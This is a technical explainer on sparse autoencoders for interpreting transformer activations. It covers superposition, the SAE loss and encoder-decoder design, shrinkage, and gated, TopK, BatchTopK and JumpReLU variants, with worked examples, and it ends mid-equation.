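# Sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs and residual streams of transformers

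## Transformer activations and why single neurons are hard to interpret

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a list of numbers from inside the larger network and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, which may contain thousands or even millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script, because the raw numbers seldom do. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a network computes from its weights and activity. It is needed because of how transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, store information.

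### One token through a transformer block

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which later layers add to. The residual stream has the same length in every layer: 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open language models common in SAE experiments.

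The body of the network is a stack of blocks, and in the usual design each block makes two additions to the stream. The attention sublayer goes first. It takes in the residual streams of the current token and the tokens before it, computes a weighted mix of their contents, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Information passes between tokens only here. The MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. Write $x$ for the token's residual vector after attention. Apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the MLP computes

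$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,x + b_{\text{up}}), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h + b_{\text{down}},$$

and the block adds $m$ to $x$. The matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ turns the residual vector into a longer one, commonly four times as long. ReLU is a nonlinearity: it sets every negative entry to zero and leaves the positive entries alone (many newer models use smoother functions with a similar shape). Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one neuron. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ then brings the vector back to the length of the residual stream.

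An activation vector is the list of numbers that the transformer computes for one token at one place, or site. Three sites in the block above matter for SAEs: the residual stream $x$, the MLP hidden activations $h$ and the MLP output $m$.

Only $h$ has coordinates that are special. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why. If a model's word vectors are multiplied by a random invertible matrix, and the next set of weights by its inverse, the model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate of the vectors now holds something different. There is therefore no reason to expect any particular coordinate to mean anything. The same is true of the residual stream. In the MLP, ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate of $h$ separately. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and use the word "neuron" only for its coordinates.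 The MLP output has no neurons in this sense, because it comes after the last linear map and is in the residual stream's coordinates. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to interpret single hidden dimensions of BERT, an early transformer from Google, and found no meaning in them. The MLP's neurons are the natural candidates for single numbers in a transformer that can be interpreted on their own, if any can.

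### Polysemantic neurons

Most single neurons have no clear interpretation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a very simple transformer with one block and 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. No useful description covers all four. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Vision models have polysemantic neurons too. For example, one neuron in Inception v1 fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

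Searching all the neurons for a property can also turn up almost nothing. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the one-block model's training data. Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with Arabic among the 20 examples that activated them most, and found only one neuron, with one Arabic example. Of its other 19 examples, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic. The MLP did carry information about Arabic script, but as a pattern over many neurons.

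The training objective may be part of the reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average prediction loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ favors this polysemantic neuron. The same group had tried to build interpretable models by forcing neurons to be active rarely, down to one active neuron at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore don't prove superposition, although most SAE work starts from that explanation.

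### More directions than dimensions

Superposition presupposes the linear representation hypothesis. This is the claim that an activation vector is a sum of fixed directions, one for each feature, scaled by how strongly that feature is present:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,a_i, \qquad a_i \in \mathbb{R}^d.$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the current text and $a_i$ is its direction. Elhage and colleagues divide the claim into decomposability (the vector breaks up into features that one can understand independently) and linearity (each feature has a direction). The features can be very complicated functions of the text, since only the step from features to vector has to be linear. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish this claim from what they call linear accessibility, which earlier work had tended to conflate with it. Linear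 accessibility means that one can approximately recover each $z_i$ from $x$ with a single dot product. The network's computation depends on this, since every neuron in the next MLP begins with a dot product.

Real models satisfy the hypothesis only in part. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every feature has a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version has known counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot capture. The weak version has many supporting cases, but Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis, because finding a linear direction for one feature in one model implies nothing about other features or models. Whether a representation appears linear can also depend on which feature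 researchers look for. Lee and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white in its activations only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence against linearity until others, trained to separate "my" pieces from "your" pieces, reached 99%.

The superposition hypothesis adds that $m$ is larger than $d$: the network represents more features than the activation vector has dimensions, and does so by giving them directions that are almost orthogonal. A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. The price is interference. Take directions of length one and read off feature $i$ with a dot product:

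$$\langle a_i, x\rangle = z_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,\langle a_i, a_j\rangle.$$

Each of the other active features adds a small error to the reading. Inactive features add none, because their $z_j$ is zero, which is why sparsity matters so much. Suppose that at most $k$ features are active at once, with strengths no greater than 1, and that every two directions overlap by less than $\varepsilon/k$. Then the total error stays below $\varepsilon$, however many features the model has. Garg and colleagues use this argument to show that on the order of $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough, and they prove a nearly matching lower bound. The total number of features can therefore be exponential in the number of dimensions, but the number active at once can grow only roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions. With a nonlinear decoder, about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough, by classical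 results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such an arrangement in a toy setting, where a network had to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse the features are. The ReLU makes the difference because, together with a slightly negative bias, it sets small values leaked from other features to zero. Elhage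 and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and how well these results describe MLP neurons in particular is a separate question.

### Recovery as a dictionary problem

If both hypotheses hold, each activation vector is a sparse combination of feature directions. We can collect as many activation vectors as we like, but we don't know the directions $a_i$, the values $z_i$ or even the number of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) define the task as learning a set of directions that includes a close match for every unknown one, given many vectors that combine them sparsely. This is sparse dictionary learning. The learned set is called the dictionary, and it is overcomplete when it has more directions than the vectors have dimensions. Principal component analysis, the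 familiar tool for finding directions in data, returns at most $d$ directions, so it cannot recover all the features when superposition represents more than $d$ of them.

Even with the right dictionary, working out which features produced a given vector means solving for $m$ unknowns with only $d$ equations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, representing red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of the three arrows cancel, so a dark red made of one third red lands on the same point as a salmon pink made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. If at most two colours may be present at once, each point corresponds to only one combination, but salmon and white, which need all three, can no longer be represented. In high dimensions, finding the sparsest combination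 of features that exactly produces a vector is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so practical algorithms approximate it.

Finding a dictionary that fits the activation vectors would prove little if several different ones fit equally well. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) rule this out under idealised conditions. They assume that a well-behaved dictionary describes every activation vector exactly with at most $K$ active directions, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs in sufficiently varied amounts. Then no other well-behaved dictionary of the same size does it with $K$ directions, none of any size does it with fewer, and any smaller one needs at least $2K$ for some inputs. The theorem does not show that such features exist, and Peng and colleagues note that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt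 the premise.

### Early history

The technique comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field learned a sparse code for natural images to explain the response properties of cells in the visual cortex. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, as superposition requires.

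Language researchers later applied dictionary learning to word vectors. For example, they split the vector for "apple" into parts for fruit, dessert and mobile technology. Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, extended this to transformers by learning one dictionary for all the layers of a 12-layer BERT. They reasoned that each layer's output is a running sum of what the layers below have added. They inferred the coefficients with an iterative solver.

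In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge replaced the solver with an autoencoder in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. The autoencoder had one hidden layer and a penalty on that layer's activity. On artificial data, it recovered the directions that had generated the data, which somewhat surprised the team.

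Two papers in 2023 made SAEs a common tool. Cunningham and colleagues trained them mainly on the residual streams of Pythia models and used a language model to score how interpretable the results were. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, worked on the MLP hidden activations of their one-block transformer at much larger scale, with 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. They had tried the classical algorithms but preferred the autoencoder because it handles very large datasets and is about as powerful as an MLP layer. A stronger solver might find directions that the transformer itself cannot read.

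### Latents and features

The literature uses the word "feature" for two different things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "network features", which are unknown, from "dictionary features", which the autoencoder learns. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which extended the method to a commercial model, uses "feature" for the units of the SAE's hidden layer, as Bricken and colleagues had done. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) uses "SAE feature" and "latent" interchangeably.

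A latent is one unit of the SAE's hidden layer, together with the weights that determine when it activates and its decoder direction, the vector it contributes to the reconstruction when active. A feature is a variable that the transformer is hypothesised to represent, whether or not any SAE finds it. Researchers can inspect latents as soon as training ends, but features are theoretical and their definition is not very settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as any property of the input that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network, which they admit is slightly circular.

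A latent may not correspond to any feature. On Conjecture's artificial data, where the true directions were known, an autoencoder with too weak a sparsity penalty reconstructed its inputs well but recovered the directions poorly. The true directions in a language model aren't known, so the same comparison can't be made there. Bricken and colleagues also raise the possibility that a latent could reflect a pattern in the training text that plays no part in the model's computation, because an SAE is trained only on activation vectors and not on what the transformer does with them.

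## The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE's encoder takes an activation vector and computes how active each latent is. Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction by that amount and adds up the results to approximate the original vector. Training adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most latents at zero.

### From activation vector to reconstruction

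In the basic design, which Bricken and colleagues used on their one-block transformer, an activation vector $x$ goes through two equations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The SAE first subtracts the decoder bias $b_d$ from its input. This bias is a learned vector that is the same for every input, and subtracting it means the latents only have to describe how the input differs from that baseline. The encoder matrix $W_e$ has one row $w_i$ for each latent $i$. To compute the latent's activation $f_i$, the SAE takes the dot product of $w_i$ with the shifted vector, adds the $i$-th entry of the encoder bias $b_e$ and applies ReLU.

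The decoder matrix $W_d$ has one column $d_i$ for each latent, which is its decoder direction. The second equation is therefore a weighted sum of directions:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Apart from the baseline, this has the same form as the sum of feature directions in the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in place of features.

In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, which has 4,096 latents for an MLP with 512 neurons, the encoder and decoder matrices each have about 2.1 million weights. They estimate that an SAE with 100 times as many latents as inputs, on an MLP with 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters.

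Some later SAEs, including those in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), don't subtract $b_d$ from the input. This doesn't change what an SAE can compute, because $W_e(x-b_d)+b_e$ equals $W_e x + (b_e - W_e b_d)$ and the encoder bias can absorb the difference. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) still defines SAEs with the original two equations.

### The two terms of the loss

Training minimises the average of this quantity over a large set of activation vectors:

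$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the latent activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses.

The loss needs both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The penalty alone is smallest when every latent is always zero. With only the error, there is a trivial solution once there are at least twice as many latents as dimensions, in which each coordinate gets one latent for its positive values and one for its negative values. This gives perfect reconstruction, but about half of these latents are active on every token, and the dictionary only reproduces the original coordinates.

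The L1 penalty takes the place of a count of active latents, which gradient descent can't minimize directly because small changes to the weights leave the count the same. The L1 penalty has a slope, which is the same for weak and strong activations. A latent stays active on a token only if its direction reduces the error by enough to outweigh the added penalty. The penalty also lowers the activations of latents that help reconstruct the token, a side effect known as shrinkage, which later activation functions are designed to avoid.

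The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction error. When Anthropic trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the MLP of a one-layer model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 reduced the average number of active latents per token from about 100 to about 20 and increased the normalised squared error from 0.03 to 0.13. No value of $\lambda$ is correct in itself, and two SAEs trained with different values can decompose the same activation vector quite differently.

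Bricken and colleagues think squared error also avoids a problem with prediction loss, which can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Because the SAE's loss does not include the transformer's predictions, a latent's effect on them can serve as an independent check.

### Why the length of a decoder direction matters

With the loss as written, the penalty can be made arbitrarily small without switching off any latent. Doubling every decoder direction and halving every encoder row and every entry of the encoder bias halves each latent's activation, and therefore the penalty, but leaves the reconstruction exactly the same. Each repetition of this rescaling halves the penalty again.

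Bricken and colleagues close the loophole by requiring every decoder direction to have length one, as Cunningham and colleagues also do. Templeton and colleagues leave the lengths free and put them into the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|_2.$$

Doubling $d_i$ and halving $f_i$ now leaves both the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged. The latent's effective activation is $f_i\|d_i\|_2$, the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. After training, one can divide each direction by its length and multiply the matching encoder row and bias by that length. The resulting SAE has unit-length directions and the same reconstructions and penalty.

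Because of this conversion, the two versions have the same lowest possible loss, so if one works better, its training must get closer to that minimum. The fixed length complicates training. Bricken and colleagues at first reset every direction to length one after each step, which threw away part of the update that the optimiser had computed. Removing that part of the gradient before the step gave a small improvement. Anthropic considered the move to free lengths the most important change to its training set-up. With the old set-up, wide SAEs often had a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical latents. But the team also made several other changes and did not test every change separately, so it is uncertain how much this one contributed.

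### Three directions in a plane

A small example can be worked by hand. Take activation vectors with two entries and three latents, whose decoder directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

In this example, the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, all biases are zero, and the dot product of any two different directions is $-0.5$. The two inputs to the encoder are the first direction and the sum of the first two directions.

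| Input | Dot products | Latents after ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2d_1 = (2,\,0)$ | $2,\,-1,\,-1$ | $2,\,0,\,0$ | $(2,\,0)$ |
| $d_1+d_2 = \left(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$ | $0.5,\,0.5,\,-1$ | $0.5,\,0.5,\,0$ | $\left(\tfrac14,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\right)$ |

The first input comes back exactly. It does overlap with the second and third directions, but the overlaps are negative and ReLU removes them.

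The second input should give latents of 1, 1 and 0. The first latent's dot product is 0.5, because it adds $-0.5$ from the second direction to the correct value of 1, and the second latent is halved in the same way. ReLU doesn't correct this, because both totals are still positive. The right two latents are active at half the right strength, so the reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length. Superposition causes this interference, which in this example produces errors only when two latents are active together.

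Doubling the encoder weights would repair the second input, but the first would then come back as $(4, 0)$ instead of $(2, 0)$.

### Why the encoder and decoder differ

The example used the same vectors for the encoder and the decoder, which is called tying the weights. Cunningham and colleagues also did this, because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be close to the one that defines it. Tying also halves the memory and leaves only one vector per feature to interpret. They found that it did not reduce performance on the residual stream but caused some loss on MLP data.

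Bricken and colleagues left the weights untied, and most later work does the same. A second calculation shows what this gains. Suppose that two directions in the plane are similar, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) With tied weights, the input $d_1$ gives latents of 1 and 0.8, so the second latent fires strongly on something that isn't there. If the encoder rows are instead

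$$w_1 = \left(1,\,-\tfrac43\right), \qquad w_2 = \left(0,\,\tfrac53\right),$$

then $w_1$ is perpendicular to $d_2$, and $w_2$ is perpendicular to $d_1$. Each latent reads its own direction at full strength and ignores the other. The price is that the encoder row and decoder direction of each latent no longer point the same way: their cosine similarity is 0.6.

A latent's encoder row and decoder direction can differ because the encoder detects a feature and the decoder represents it. A good decoder direction is the vector the latent should contribute when it is active. A good encoder row also has to keep the latent from activating on other directions that are easily confused with its own. For example, Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as text, whose decoder directions were very similar but whose encoder rows were further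 apart.

Neel Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, compared the encoder and decoder weights of an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on a one-layer transformer with 2,048 MLP neurons. Excluding the latents that almost never fired, which were about 60% of the total, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction was about 0.5. Two random 2,048-dimensional vectors would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the two directions are clearly related but far from identical. A bug let the lengths of the decoder vectors drift during training, and Nanda warns that this may have affected other results.

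The values vary among other SAEs. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean of 0.57 and finds that latents whose decoder directions have close neighbours tend to have less well-aligned encoders, as one would expect if interference causes the difference. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports averages of about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, but about 0.55 in the early layers. Averages in a similar collection for Llama 3.1 were well below the Gemma values throughout.

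Encoder and decoder directions may also differ for a reason other than interference between similar directions. Zhang and Wang point out that a transformer's activation vectors cluster around a common mean direction. An encoder row close to that direction would make its latent fire on almost every token, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so the rows end up nearly perpendicular to the mean direction. The penalty does not have this effect on the decoder directions.

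Untying has no advantage if the true directions are all perpendicular. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves this in a toy model, provided that each latent stands for a single concept. If the true directions overlap, however, tying can distort the dictionary. According to *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), training pushes the directions of a tied SAE towards right angles when their latents are often active together. If the transformer's own directions for those features overlap, the SAE may then learn the wrong ones.

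Untied weights also mean that one can't judge a latent by its decoder direction alone. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M whose decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, while their encoder rows had a similarity of only 0.21. One fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Yet adding either direction to the model had almost the same effect on its output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that an SAE can also learn the right decoder direction for a latent that almost never fires, because other latents usually become active instead.

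### One pass instead of a search

Untied weights cannot remove all interference. In the example with three directions, suppose the first latent must equal the amount of $d_1$ in the input whenever at most two directions are present. This must hold at every strength, which rules out a bias, so the latent's encoder row $w_1$ must satisfy $w_1\cdot d_1 = 1$. The inputs $d_1+d_2$ and $d_1+d_3$ must also give 1, so $w_1$ must be perpendicular to both $d_2$ and $d_3$. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, but it gives $w_1\cdot d_1 = 0$.

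*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder consisting of one linear map and a ReLU cannot recover every sparse combination of sources when there are more sources than dimensions and two or more can be active at once. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. The theorem concerns exact recovery of all combinations, so it is compatible with older results in which such an encoder, starting close to the right dictionary, succeeds on most randomly drawn combinations.

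The alternative is sparse coding, which searches for the best latents separately for each input. Because the exact search is NP-hard, practical methods search greedily or solve an easier problem, such as minimising the squared error plus an L1 penalty with the dictionary held fixed. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the input $d_1+d_2$ from the table, this minimisation gives latents of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, with a loss of 0.19. The single pass gave 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with a loss of 0.35. The first two latents from the minimisation fall short of 1 because of shrinkage.

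Bricken and colleagues describe the encoder as a linear, amortised approximation to such algorithms. "Amortised" means that training learns a single function that computes the code for any input in one step, which replaces a separate search for each input. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every activation vector.

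Bricken and colleagues use the SAE's encoder instead of a stronger method partly for speed and partly because a stronger method might find features that the transformer itself cannot read. The SAE's encoder is less likely to do this because each latent computes a dot product, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, as a neuron in an MLP layer does. A single neuron reading the same vector could therefore detect anything that a single latent can.

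O'Neill and colleagues consider the standard encoder too restrictive, since a transformer builds its representations over many attention and MLP layers. They trained three kinds of encoder on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small: the standard one, an MLP with a hidden layer, and an iterative sparse coding algorithm. One copy of GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent, and another used the explanation to predict which examples would activate the latent. The median score for these predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for the MLP encoder and about 0.6 for the other two. The MLP encoder also had a slightly lower reconstruction error with fewer active latents, although 22% of its latents were dead, compared with 11% for the standard encoder.

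This is good evidence that a stronger encoder need not make latents harder to interpret. It doesn't settle the original worry, because the scores measure how well a description predicts a latent's activity, and a latent could score highly even if the transformer never used it. Interpretability also didn't always rise with the strength of the method. The iterative algorithm did no better than the standard encoder, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to poor tuning. But Bricken and colleagues' argument also has a gap, because a transformer can combine the outputs of many neurons over several layers. It may well be able to use information that no single neuron, and therefore no single latent, can detect.

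## Controlling how many latents fire

The L1 penalty shrinks latents' activations, so most newer SAEs replace it with a rule that determines which latents fire without changing the size of their activations. These SAEs reconstruct their inputs better at the same L0, the average number of latents active on a token. The right value for L0 is less clear.

### Shrinkage

Suppose that a single latent is active, that its decoder direction is correct and has length one, and that the input contains this direction at strength $a$. The loss then depends only on the latent's activation $f$:

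$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

The derivative, $-2(a-f)+\lambda$, is zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the best activation is 1.8. The loss there is $0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76$, while the correct activation of 2 has a loss of 0.80. The loss is lower at the wrong value even though a perfect reconstruction is possible and would use no more latents. The shortfall is 0.2 at every strength above 0.2, so weak activations lose a larger fraction of their value. An input of strength 0.4 is reconstructed at half its size, and anything below 0.2 is reconstructed as zero.

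Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measure shrinkage with a number $\gamma$, chosen so that dividing all of an SAE's reconstructions by $\gamma$ minimises the squared error. Without shrinkage, $\gamma$ is 1. For ReLU SAEs on the neurons of a one-layer transformer, $\gamma$ was below 1 and fell further as $\lambda$ rose. Scaling the activations back up after training does not fully correct shrinkage, because the penalty also affects which encoder and decoder directions the SAE learns.

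A related problem with ReLU is that the encoder cannot change the cut-off for firing without also changing the size of the activations that get through. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy model. Suppose that a latent's pre-activation $z$, the input to its activation function, is 2 when a feature is present, and that interference from other features makes it 0.3 when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the 0.3 through, so the latent fires when it shouldn't. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.3 stops this but also reduces the correct activation from 2 to 1.7.

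### Gated SAEs

Gated SAEs compute the two things separately. For latent $i$, with encoder row $w_i$,

$$g_i = w_i\cdot(x-b_d) + b_i^{\text{gate}}, \qquad f_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i>0]\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s_i\,w_i\cdot(x-b_d) + b_i^{\text{mag}}\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[g_i>0]$ is 1 when the gate value $g_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so it determines whether the latent fires, and the second factor determines how strongly. Both factors use the same row $w_i$, so each latent needs only two extra parameters, a positive scale $s_i$ and a second bias.

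The indicator is flat on both sides of its jump, which means that the reconstruction error gives the gate no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore train with three terms:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(g_i) \;+\; \|x-\hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(g))\|_2^2.$$

The L1 penalty now applies only to the gate values. On its own it would close every gate, so the third term measures how well the gate values reconstruct the input. This second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which keeps the shrunken gate values from influencing the dictionary. Gated SAEs had a $\gamma$ of about 1 on the one-layer transformer. Running the decoder a second time adds 50% to the computation in each training step. Total training time usually rises by much less, because much of that time is spent producing or loading the activation vectors.

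The gate is open when $w_i\cdot(x-b_d)$ exceeds $-b_i^{\text{gate}}$, or equivalently when the argument of the ReLU exceeds $b_i^{\text{mag}} - s_i b_i^{\text{gate}}$. A gated latent is therefore an ordinary latent with a threshold. JumpReLU SAEs, described below, learn that threshold directly.

### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the sparsity penalty. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

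$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x-b_d)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2.$$

The TopK loss doesn't favour small activations, which removes the cause of shrinkage. Choosing $k$ also sets L0 directly, whereas with an L1 penalty, researchers need several training runs to find the $\lambda$ that gives the desired L0. TopK also seems to remove spurious weak activations. Gao and colleagues built simple explanations of latents from short token patterns. At a similar L0, these patterns matched a share of activations more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false positives.

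A drawback of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of latents, however much information the token's activation vector holds. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this by keeping the $nk$ largest pre-activations in a batch of $n$ tokens, whichever tokens they belong to. With $k = 2$ and two tokens whose pre-activations are (5, 4, 3, 1) and (2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1), TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 2 and 0.5 on the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 on the first and only the 2 on the second. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the same difference using Lagrange multipliers, which act as a penalty on each active latent. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch.

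The number of active latents in BatchTopK SAEs does vary from token to token. In one SAE that Bussmann and colleagues examined, it ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the start-of-text token, which carries little information.

A drawback of pooling is that whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the pooled selection with a fixed threshold. They calculate it by taking the smallest activation that survives selection in each batch and averaging these values over a number of batches. The batch in the example above would contribute 2 to this average. This single threshold applies to all the SAE's latents.

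### JumpReLU

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent and penalises the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_0,$$

where $\|f\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries of $f$. In the one-latent example, an active latent now costs 0.4 whatever its size, so the best activation is exactly 2. Turning the latent off would save 0.4 and add an error of $a^2$, so the latent should fire whenever $a$ is above $\sqrt{0.4}\approx 0.63$.

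With JumpReLU, the number of active latents can vary from token to token, as with BatchTopK, but each latent has its own threshold. JumpReLU also avoids the partial sort that TopK needs, but its thresholds are difficult to train.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a latent's threshold is zero on practically every token, so its average over a batch is zero as well. Suppose the threshold is raised from 1 to 1.01. On a token where the latent's pre-activation is 1.3, the latent still fires at 1.3 and the penalty is the same. On a token where the pre-activation is 0.7, the latent stays off. The loss changes only on tokens whose pre-activation lies between the old threshold and the new one, and it jumps there.

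The average loss over all possible tokens, however, does change smoothly. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability density of the latent's pre-activation at the threshold. Raising the threshold by a tiny amount $\delta$ turns the latent off on a fraction $p(\theta)\,\delta$ of tokens. On each of them the penalty falls by $\lambda$ and the squared error changes by some amount $R$, usually a rise. The gradient of the average loss is then

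$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta} = \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid z=\theta]-\lambda\big)\,p(\theta).$$

If a barely active latent reduces the error by more than $\lambda$, gradient descent lowers the latent's threshold, and if it reduces the error by less, gradient descent raises it.

Estimating this gradient takes tokens whose pre-activations are close to the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* obtains it with a straight-through estimator, which uses the real jump to compute the SAE's output and substitutes an artificial slope when computing gradients:

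$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\mathbf{1}[z>\theta] \to -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) \to -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The kernel $K(u)$ is 1 when $u$ is between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and 0 elsewhere. The artificial slope is therefore nonzero only in a window around the threshold, whose width is the bandwidth $\varepsilon$. With these slopes, the chain rule gives the following gradient over a batch of $N$ tokens:

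$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(2\theta\,d\cdot(x_n-\hat{x}_n)-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{z_n-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

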